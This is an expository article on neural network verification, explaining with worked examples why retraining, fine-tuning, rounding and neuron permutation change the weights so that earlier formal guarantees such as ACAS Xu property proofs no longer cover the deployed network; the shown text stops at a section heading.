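# Why retraining a neural network invalidates its earlier formal guarantees

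## What a formal guarantee covers and what retraining changes

A formal guarantee on a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network, with a specific set of weights, satisfies a stated requirement for every input in a stated region. Testing cannot prove this because it covers finitely many inputs, and the region usually contains infinitely many. Engineers want such proofs for networks that help steer aircraft and cars, but they also want to keep training those networks as new data arrive. Retraining changes the weights, and the earlier proof covers only the old weights.

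### Networks, properties and verifiers

Most work on formal guarantees deals with ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases, which count as weights from here on) and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each result z. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes the values of layer i as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ). The last layer often omits the ReLU. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, which is on when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and off when the output is zero.

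A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. Properties are always partial descriptions of good behaviour. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. One can prove narrower properties, for instance that a small change to the pixels of a particular photograph never changes the label, or that a controller never exceeds a speed limit.

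A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and then proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition), or stops without an answer. A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property. A complete one, given enough time, always finds a proof or a counterexample. Because software bugs can make a verifier unsound, the annual competition for these tools includes a set of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool that reports a proof of any of them probably has a fault.

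### How a verifier reaches a proof

Bound propagation is the verification method that needs the least computation. The verifier starts from the range of each input, computes a range that must contain each first-layer neuron's value, and repeats this layer by layer up to the output. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons that receive x and −x, and an output that adds their values. The verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Plain interval arithmetic puts each neuron's value between 0 and 1, and therefore their sum between 0 and 2. The proof fails even though the true maximum is 1, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the shared input, which prevents both neurons from reaching 1 at the same time.

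*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced a tighter description, now known as the triangle relaxation. If a neuron's input c lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output d satisfies the linear inequalities d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l). On a graph of d against c, these enclose a triangle, and the bent line of the ReLU forms two of its sides. In the example, the third inequality limits one neuron's output to (x + 1)/2 and the other's to (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1 and the property follows. The triangle also contains points that no real neuron can produce, such as c = 0 with d = 0.5, so a bound derived from it may be loose but is always valid.

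The triangle is unnecessary for many neurons because they are always on or always off. A neuron is always on if the lower bound on its input is above zero, and always off if the upper bound is zero or less. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines these neurons as stable and the rest as unstable. If x in the example ranged only from 0.2 to 1, both neurons would be stable and the network would compute x.

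The activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. When the pattern is fixed, a ReLU network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), which a verifier can bound exactly. Only the unstable neurons can be either on or off, so U of them give up to 2ᵁ cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

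Branch and bound is the standard way to avoid most of those cases. When the relaxation is too loose to settle the property, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with an unstable neuron on and the other with it off. It then computes a tighter bound for each case and keeps splitting only where the bound still fails. A case closes when the lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive is above zero. Under the stopping rule in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the property holds once every case has closed. On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons determined whether each of the others was on or off. The verifier that won the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, still combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

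The search tree records the splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons. The property requires that the output plus 14 never falls below zero. At the root, before any splits, the lower bound is −7 and the accompanying counterexample is spurious, meaning it lies inside the relaxation but the network cannot produce it. After four splits, the tree has nine nodes, and all five of its end nodes have lower bounds of zero or more. Each node fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the others open, so it is a partial activation pattern, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a "ReLU specification".

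A proof can also be a layer-by-layer certificate, which stores a set of bounds for each layer. The first set contains every value the first layer can take on the input region, each set implies the next, and the last implies the property. Albarghouthi traces this style of argument to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a small program correct by proving a lemma for every instruction and combining the lemmas. A checker can verify the certificate one step at a time, using only one layer's weights at each step.

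A proof usually establishes a stronger result than the property requires. In the two-neuron example, the limit was 1.5 and the proved maximum is 1. The difference of 0.5 is the verified margin, which is the proved distance between the worst-case output and a violation. The true distance may be larger because the bounds may be loose.

### ACAS Xu

The field's longest-lasting test case is a family of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. It originally used a table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table filled hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, it needed more than two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics,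 so they trained a network to approximate it.

The later version that Katz and colleagues verified replaced the single network with 45, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

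Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their verifier proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. The 2025 competition still used the ten properties, as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

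A second property requires that, under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score of the five. The verifier proved this for one network and found counterexamples for 35 others. Katz and colleagues later judged the violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The 45 networks learned different parts of the table, so the mixed results don't measure the effect of retraining. They do show that whether a network of a given architecture satisfies a property depends on its weights.

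### The weights are constants inside the theorem

A formal guarantee has this form: for every x in the region X, the output N(x; w) meets the condition C. Here "for every" applies only to the variable x, while w is a list of particular numbers. Ehlers takes networks "to be given with all their edge weights and node bias values", leaving aside how they were learned. In *Reluplex*, the logic requires the weights to be numbers, because the solver accepts a product only if one of its factors is a constant, and a network multiplies weights by neuron values, which are unknowns.

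After retraining, the network has a different list of weights, w′. The old proof neither proves nor refutes the corresponding statement about N(x; w′). The old theorem is still true, so an operator who restores the old file and runs it in the same way gets the guarantee back. Retraining invalidates the guarantee only in the sense that it no longer applies to the network now in use.

Even if retraining changes a single weight only in its seventh decimal place, the original theorem no longer covers the network. Such a change may well be harmless, but showing this takes a separate argument, such as a second theorem that every list of weights within some distance of w also satisfies the property. If the new weights are within that distance, the new network has a guarantee, but it comes from the second theorem.

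### The same weights in different arithmetic

Even before any retraining, a guarantee may not cover the network as it actually runs, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. With rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, whereas adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs on them.

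*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore separates theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. Interval arithmetic encloses the floating-point result if it adds terms in the same order as the network, but a result computed in another order can fall outside the interval. In the experiments, changing the precision or the order of summation changed a network's outputs even though its weights stayed the same, and every verifier tested missed at least one such case. The networks were deliberately constructed, so the experiments show that theoretical and practical soundness can differ, but not how often the difference matters in ordinary networks.

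Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier whose own correctness has a machine-checked proof. It certifies an image as robust when the winning class's score leads every other class's by more than that lead could shrink within a given distance of the image. On ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances of roughly two millionths or less. At the distances people use in practice, his search found none among the test images. He then altered a network for handwritten digits, adding a bias of a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and a compensating bias at the output. In exact arithmetic the two biases nearly cancel and the certificates remain valid, but in floating point the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy barely changed (98.33 per cent against 98.40), yet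 24 of the 9,549 certified images had a nearby image that the network classified differently, and there may be more because the search was incomplete.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce biases of a million, but the experiment shows that whether rounding is harmless depends on the weights. A retrained network therefore needs a new check for rounding errors as well. A guarantee meant to hold in deployment has to specify the arithmetic as well as the weights.

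### Kinds of retraining

Retraining here means any further training that changes the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the old weights, usually with new data and often in small steps. Repair is fine-tuning or editing that aims to correct particular wrong outputs while leaving the rest of the behaviour alone. In continual learning, the network keeps updating as data come in, so a proof about its current weights may soon be out of date. Retraining from scratch starts from new random weights, so a neuron in the new network need not correspond to the neuron in the same position in the old one. Engineers also change weights without any training, by rounding them to fewer digits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). All of these changes invalidate the old guarantee, but they differ in how much the new network resembles the old one.

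Ordinary software also changes often, but it is easier to re-verify than a neural network. A programmer who fixes a bug usually changes a few functions, and a program verifier can keep its proofs about the others. Most network updates, as Ugare and colleagues point out, perturb the weights across one or many layers. This is because gradient descent calculates how a small change to each trainable weight would affect the error, then adjusts all of those weights at once. If an engineer freezes the early layers, the bounds on those layers still hold. After the first changed layer, however, even a layer whose own weights are unchanged receives values from new ranges, so its old bounds need checking again.

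### Three separate questions

Retraining a verified network raises three questions that are easy to confuse but have different answers: whether the old theorem covers the new network, whether the property is still likely to hold, and whether the old proof makes the property easier to prove again.

A piece of school algebra is enough to pull them apart. Kern and Teuber, in *Proof Certificates for Neural Network Retraining*, use it to explain what a proof certificate is. Consider two equations in three unknowns, none of which may be negative:

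2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ = 5

−x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₃ = −6

Adding them gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = −1, which is impossible, so there is no solution. The instruction "add the two equations" is the certificate, and anyone can check it quickly. Verifiers work with much larger systems of this type, where the coefficients come from the network's weights and a solution would be a counterexample to the property. Now suppose the coefficient 3 changes, as a weight would in training.

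| Coefficient of x₂ in the first equation | Is there a solution? | Does adding the equations still prove that there is none? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | No | Yes |
| 2.9 | No | Yes |
| 1.9 | No | No, but adding 1.1 times the first equation to the second does |
| 1.5 | Yes: x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 2.8, x₃ = 0 | No |

The original theorem is about the system with the 3 in it and doesn't cover any of the other rows. Likewise, a theorem about a network's old weights never extends to new weights by logic alone.

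The property may or may not still hold after retraining, depending on the new weights. In this example, it holds at 2.9 and 1.9 but fails at 1.5. Ugare and colleagues start from the observation that a network and its updated version behave similarly on most inputs. That is a fair reason to expect a property to survive a light update, particularly if the verified margin was wide, but it does not prove that the property survives, because the property must hold for every input in the region.

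Whether earlier verification work can be reused is a separate question from whether the property still holds. At 2.9 the old certificate passes unchanged, and re-verification, meaning a proof of the property for the new weights, takes one addition. At 1.9 the property is true, but the old certificate needs a small correction to prove it. With real networks, the reusable part may be a search tree, as in the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, or a layer-by-layer certificate checked against the new weights. Kern and Teuber also raise the possibility of using the certificate during retraining to restrict the new weights to values for which it remains valid.

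## One training step on a small verified network

The small network in this example has nine weights, few enough to verify, train and verify again by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

Four of the nine weights connect the inputs to the neurons, two connect the neurons to the output, and three are biases, two of which start at zero. The property is that y ≥ 0 for every input in the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1.

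### The proof

On the square, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The input to h₂ ranges from −1 to 1, which makes that neuron unstable. The triangle relaxation gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and therefore y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.4. This lower bound has a minimum of −0.4 at (0, 0), where the true output is 0.1, so the relaxation alone fails to prove the property.

Splitting on whether h₂ is on or off is enough to verify the property. If h₂ is off, y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1. If h₂ is on, the x₁ terms cancel and y = 2x₂ + 0.1. Neither expression falls below 0.1 on the square, so the property holds with a verified margin of 0.1. This margin is exact because y equals 0.1 along the whole bottom edge, where x₂ = 0.

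### One step on a point outside the square

Now suppose a new training example has input (2, 1) and target output 1.1. The network outputs 3 − 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. With the squared loss ½(y − t)², where y is the output and t is the target, the derivative of the loss with respect to y is the error, y − t = 1. Gradient descent multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight by the learning rate (0.01 here) and subtracts the result from the weight. For the weight from h₁ to the output, the derivative is the error times the value of h₁, which is 3, so the weight drops from 1 to 0.97. For the weight from x₁ to h₁, the derivative is the error times x₁ times the weight from h₁ to the output, or 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, so the weight drops from 1 to 0.98. The table gives all nine updates, along with two variations on the step.

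| Weight | Before | Trained on (2, 1), rate 0.01 | Trained on (2, 1), rate 0.005 | Trained on (1, 2), rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| bias of h₁ | 0 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1 |
| x₂ to h₂ | −1 | −0.99 | −0.995 | −1 |
| bias of h₂ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| h₁ to y | 1 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
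| h₂ to y | −1 | −1.01 | −1.005 | −1 |
| bias of y | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| Lowest y on the square | 0.1 | −0.0094 | 0.045 | 0.041 |

After the step at rate 0.01, the input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 0.97 and h₂ = 1.03, so y = 0.97 × 0.97 − 1.01 × 1.03 + 0.09 = −0.0094, and the property is now false. No weight changed by more than 0.03, and the output at (2, 1) fell from 2.1 to 1.87, towards the target. The training example lies outside the square and doesn't conflict with the property, but the loss contains no term for the square, so a step that reduces the loss can still break the property.

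The inputs that violate the property form a thin triangle in the corner at (1, 0), about 0.12 long and 0.005 high. A point drawn at random from the square would land in it about once in 3,500 tries. The property is therefore false even though the two networks fit the observation by Ugare and colleagues about similar behaviour on most inputs.

At half the learning rate, the property still holds, with a lowest output of about 0.045, again at (1, 0), but the old bounds no longer prove it. The old proof relied on the input to h₁ never being negative, and that input is now −0.005 at (0, 0). The input to h₂ can reach 1.015, above its old limit of 1, and the old conclusion that y ≥ 0.1 is false. A checker that compared the stored bounds with the new weights would have to reject them. Re-verification can still use the old split into two cases, but it has to recompute the bounds in each. With h₂ off,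 y is at least 0.095. With h₂ on, y is at least 0.045, which follows from replacing h₁ by its input, since a ReLU's output is never below its input.

The last column shows a step on a different example, the input (1, 2) with target 2.1. The output there is 3.1, so the error is again 1, but h₂ is inactive. Its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore all have a derivative of zero, and the step changes only the other five weights. The lowest output on the square is then 0.0406, so the property still holds. A second step on the same example, at the same learning rate, breaks the property by lowering y at (1, 0) to −0.0075, again without changing any weight of h₂.

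### Why the change reaches other inputs

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes these derivatives, calculates each weight's derivative as the product of three factors: the error, the value that enters the weight, and the combined effect of everything between the weight and the output. In a ReLU network, the last factor is a sum over the active paths, meaning those whose neurons are all on. A weight therefore changes whenever it lies on an active path for the training example, unless its incoming value is zero or the paths cancel. The network then uses the changed weight for every other input, including those in the square.

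A short formula shows how far the effect carries. Write a for the training input and b for any other input. For a small step,

change in y(b) ≈ −(learning rate) × (error at a) × K(a, b),

where K(a, b) takes each weight, multiplies the derivative of y(a) with respect to it by the derivative of y(b) with respect to it, and adds up the products. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. For a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0), the nine products are 3, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 11. The formula predicts a fall of 0.11 at rate 0.01, more than the margin of 0.1, and a fall of 0.055 at half the rate, which is less. For a = (1, 2) the sum is 6 and the predicted fall is 0.06. All three predictions are within 0.001 of the exact results.

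K depends on how many active weights two inputs share and how strongly each input drives them, so it doesn't necessarily shrink with distance. After the step on (2, 1), the output falls by 0.23 at that point and by about 2.02 at (20, 10), which is ten times as far from the origin. Only h₂ is on at (−1, −2), so this input shares no active neuron with (1, 2), but the step on (1, 2) still lowers its output by 0.01 because all inputs share the output bias.

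The margin and learning rate in this example were chosen so that one modest training step would break the guarantee, so the example shows only that this can happen. With a wider margin or a smaller step, the property would have survived, and the margin can be used to calculate how large a weight change is certain to preserve it. The mechanism is the same in a large network, but how many of the weights a real training run changes is an open question.

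### How many weights fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and most do change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

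Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers than ordinary retraining but changes just as many weights in the layers where it is applied. It keeps the old weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A contain only 16,000 numbers, but adding their product generally changes all one million entries of W. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, applied LoRA to the attention layers of OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.28 billion weights. The numbers they trained amounted to 0.16 per cent of the model's weight count, and the update covered every position in the attention matrices.

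Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, looked like an exception. Mukherjee and colleagues found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not changed in models trained with seven such algorithms. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86 per cent were unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched the originals on tests, and no weight differed by more than 0.0001.

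These counts treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, which is reasonable for most purposes but not for a theorem about exact weights. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the unchanged share for one of the models, Eurus-7b-kto, drops from 96 to 72 per cent. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a test equivalent to exact equality in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which these models are stored. On a newer set of models, it found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning does therefore leave more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, but the early figures were too high.

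Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in this rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changed. A typical step in reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003, so this would take about 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent of the rounded weights do not change.

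In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that each training step of a 30-billion-weight model changed over 99 per cent of the weights in the 32-bit master copy, about 0.6 per cent in the bfloat16 copy and 0.07 per cent in an 8-bit format. Small changes add up in the master copy, so a run whose single steps alter 1 per cent of the rounded weights can end with half of them altered. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) removed the rounding by training in 32-bit arithmetic. The models performed just as well, but the updates no longer left most weights unchanged.

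Researchers still differ over the rest of the explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write, which calls for little change. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole cause, since the master copy accumulates small changes, and that the structure of the pretrained model steers the larger updates into particular regions. They compared five models trained from one starting point on different data and found that the changed positions overlapped more than chance would predict. (Such a comparison needs a common starting point, because separately trained networks may hold similar neurons in a different order.)

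For a formal guarantee, the relevant count is the number of weights that changed in the deployed copy. If the operator deploys the bfloat16 weights, a weight that rounds to its old value is unchanged, even if it changed in the master copy. If every weight rounded to its old value, the deployed network would still be the verified one, but every run in these studies changed many millions of weights.

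### Sparse changes are not local changes

The weights changed by a sparse update are spread across the layers, so a layer-by-layer certificate would need checking almost from the start. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every weight matrix; the exception was the normalization layers, which hardly change. In the model that Hu and colleagues measured, about 95 per cent of the weight arrays contained at least one changed entry after every step. Much of the old proof would remain intact if the changed weights were all in the last few layers, as they are when an engineer freezes the early ones.

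Within a layer, too, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to the number of affected inputs. If 1,000 entries change in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, one in each row and column, only 0.1 per cent of the entries differ, but the change has full rank, so every non-zero vector entering the layer produces a different result. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined were also sparse, with more than 99 per cent of the maximum rank. A LoRA update of rank 8, by contrast, can alter all million entries without affecting vectors that are orthogonal to eight particular directions. Few vectors are exactly orthogonal to all eight, so LoRA isn't local either.

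In the simplest example, only one parameter changes. Lowering the small network's output bias by 0.11 lowers y by 0.11 at every input, which breaks the property along the entire bottom edge of the square.

Some large models contain single weights with a comparable reach. Subramanian and colleagues studied "super weights", a handful of weights that earlier research had found to be critical. Setting them to zero in OLMo-1B multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 3,600. They then trained only the 100 largest such weights and froze the rest. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 61 to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64 per cent, so the damage came from the choice of weights rather than their small number. In five other models, however, zeroing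 the largest weights had no measurable effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case, though from deletion rather than training, in which switching off three of more than a billion neurons made a 72-billion-weight model collapse on every task.

Useful training can be just as sparse. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only a random 1 per cent of a model's weights, and repeated this with 20 different random picks. Nearly all of the resulting models matched or beat the test scores of a model with all its weights trained, although any two picks had almost no weights in common.

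However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier skills much better than supervised fine-tuning does, so its updates are gentler in that sense. Weight change doesn't explain this well. In their experiments on a small image classifier, measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot, while a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved on the new task accounted for 96 per cent. Forgetting is also an average over test questions, so measuring it can miss a broken guarantee. The small verified network would have scored perfectly on most random tests of its property even after the training step that broke it.

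### Minimal verified edits

Training doesn't guarantee a small change to a network, but a verifier can find the smallest change that corrects a given set of mistakes. Verifiers usually hold the weights fixed and search over inputs. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) fixed a list of inputs that the network got wrong and searched over changes to the weights of one layer. For a fixed input, the values that enter that layer are constants, so the unknown weight changes can be treated as inputs to a new network, and an ordinary verifier can search over them. The resulting edit provably corrects the network's output on every listed input and is provably the smallest such edit to that layer, up to a small tolerance.

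Neither guarantee covers inputs that are not on the list. Goldberger and colleagues tried the method on an ACAS Xu network that violated one of its properties. They corrected a known counterexample, ran the verifier again, added the new counterexample it found to the list, and repeated. The first two edits each changed one output-layer weight and the third changed two, all by a few thousandths. The counterexamples were far from one another, and after several days the researchers stopped the program while it was still trying to verify the third edit, leaving a network with fewer known faults but no proof that it satisfied the property.

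Their other experiment tested how much a minimal edit can change a network's behavior. They trained a network to read handwritten digits and to give prearranged wrong answers on 100 secret images, called watermarks, which let an owner recognize a stolen copy. They then looked for the smallest edit to the output layer that would change the answer on one watermark. When they measured size by adding up all the weight changes, the edit in the example they plotted altered one weight out of 1,500. Accuracy on ordinary digits after such edits averaged 94 per cent, down from 97, but in the worst case it fell to 56. In one run, an edit aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of them with no significant loss of accuracy. These edits changed few weights but changed them a lot, by a total of about 28 on average, so they provide little evidence about the small weight changes made in fine-tuning. They do show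 that making the smallest possible edit to the weights does not guarantee a small change in the outputs.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, draw the same conclusion and limit the change in the function instead. Their example is close to the small network. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, and it computes y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The property requires y to stay between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. An output bias of −1 would lower the maximum, at (1, 1), from 3 to 2, but it would also lower the output at (0, 0) from 0 to −1, which violates the lower bound.

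Fu and Li keep the old weights and add a small second network, the patch, beside the old one. All the violations lie in the region where both neurons are on. There the patch adds −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which lowers the output to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9) and to exactly 2 at (1, 1). Extra ReLU neurons detect whether an input is inside the region and shut the patch off outside it. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the patch fades out over a narrow border. Beyond the border, the patched network gives the same outputs as the old one, at least in exact arithmetic, so an old theorem about those inputs still holds. Gradient descent leaves no such region of unchanged outputs, because it changes the output bias, which affects the output even for inputs that share no active neuron with the training example.

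## Permuted neurons in a network trained twice

Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, usually perform about equally well, but their lists of weights look unrelated. Part of the difference is only in the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's function, because the next layer adds up the same terms. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen with noting this symmetry in 1990.

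Reordering a layer's neurons by a permutation matrix P changes the incoming weights W and biases b to PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights V to VPᵀ. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so ReLU(PWx + Pb) = P ReLU(Wx + b), and the Pᵀ in the next layer cancels the P.

Each 50-neuron layer of an ACAS Xu network can be ordered in 50! ways, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. The six hidden layers can be reordered independently, so (50!)⁶, or about 8 × 10³⁸⁶, lists of weights give the same function. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at 10³⁴⁹⁸. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random initialization and gradient descent both treat all neurons in a layer alike. Training is therefore equally likely to produce any of these orderings, and a second run has practically no chance of reproducing the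 first run's order.

ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the output unchanged. Each of the 300 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network can have its own a. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, expect this symmetry to matter less in practice, because gradient descent tends to balance the sizes of the weights and so favours one scaling. Tanh networks have a similar sign-flip symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that the reorderings and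 sign flips form a group, so any sequence of them is equivalent to a single transformation in the group, and each can be undone.

### Swapping the neurons of the small network

With its two neurons swapped, the small network becomes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = −h₁ + h₂ + 0.1

Four of the nine weights have changed, each by 2. The distance between the old and new weights (the square root of the summed squared changes) is 4, about 80 times the length of the training step that broke the property. The network still produces the same output for every input, and the property still holds with a verified margin of 0.1.

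The old proof fails if a verifier follows it literally. It splits only on neuron 2, which now computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and is stable on the square. The case with neuron 2 on therefore contains the whole square, and the case with it off contains only the corner (0, 0). Neuron 1 is now the unstable one, and the first case still uses the triangle relaxation for it, so the lower bound on y stays at −0.4. A layer-by-layer certificate also fails, because it would include the bound that neuron 2 never exceeds 1, but neuron 2 now reaches 2 at (1, 1).

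Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 throughout the proof repairs both, so a guarantee can be carried over when the permutation is known. The old theorem proves the property for the old function, and a line of algebra shows that the new weights give the same function, so the property holds for the new weights too. Finding the permutation is also easy when one network is an exact copy of the other except for the order of its neurons. A program can match the first-layer neurons that have the same incoming weights, put them in the old order, and then do the same for the next layer. Rescaling needs slightly more care. If neuron 2 of the original network is rescaled by a = 2, its upper bound doubles from 1 to 2 and must be updated in the certificate. The search tree needs no change, because multiplying by a positive factor never turns a neuron on or off.

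Reordering a layer's neurons also changes the order in which the next layer adds its terms. This can change the rounding error, so a guarantee that specifies the arithmetic needs a new rounding check even if the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

### Straight lines between trained networks

Two separate training runs don't produce networks that are exact permuted copies of each other. Researchers usually test how close they come by measuring the error of networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights, w and w′. These networks have weights (1 − λ)w + λw′, for λ between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest rise in error above the two ends. If it is close to zero, the two trained networks are linearly connected.

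A difference in neuron order alone can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same useful function. Averaging the weights of the small network and its swapped copy sets both weights on x₂ and both output weights to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0.1 for every input.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave two training runs the same random starting weights and varied only the order of the training examples and the random distortions applied to them. They tested image classifiers from LeNet, with 266,000 weights, up to the larger ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Along the straight line between the two runs' final weights, LeNet's error rose by less than a percentage point, while the error of every other network rose to the level of random guessing. Reusing the random seed for the starting weights is therefore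 not enough to make a second run comparable with the first.

Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before making the two copies. In the smaller networks, the copies ended up linearly connected if they had shared the first 1.5 to 3 per cent of training. In the two largest networks, they did so if they had shared the first 16 to 20 per cent. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, and it made no difference.

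Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of the barriers between separate runs come from neuron order, so that a suitable permutation would remove them in wide enough networks. They could not test this directly because trying every ordering is feasible only up to about 16 neurons in a single layer, which already means some 2 × 10¹³ networks. Instead they trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between separate runs with those between randomly permuted copies of one run. The barriers were very similar across widths, depths and datasets. Ainsworth and colleagues object that they would also be similar if separate runs differed in ways no permutation could fix, since both kinds of pair would then have high barriers for different reasons. Their objection seems right, which makes searching for actual permutations the better test.

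### Aligning the neurons

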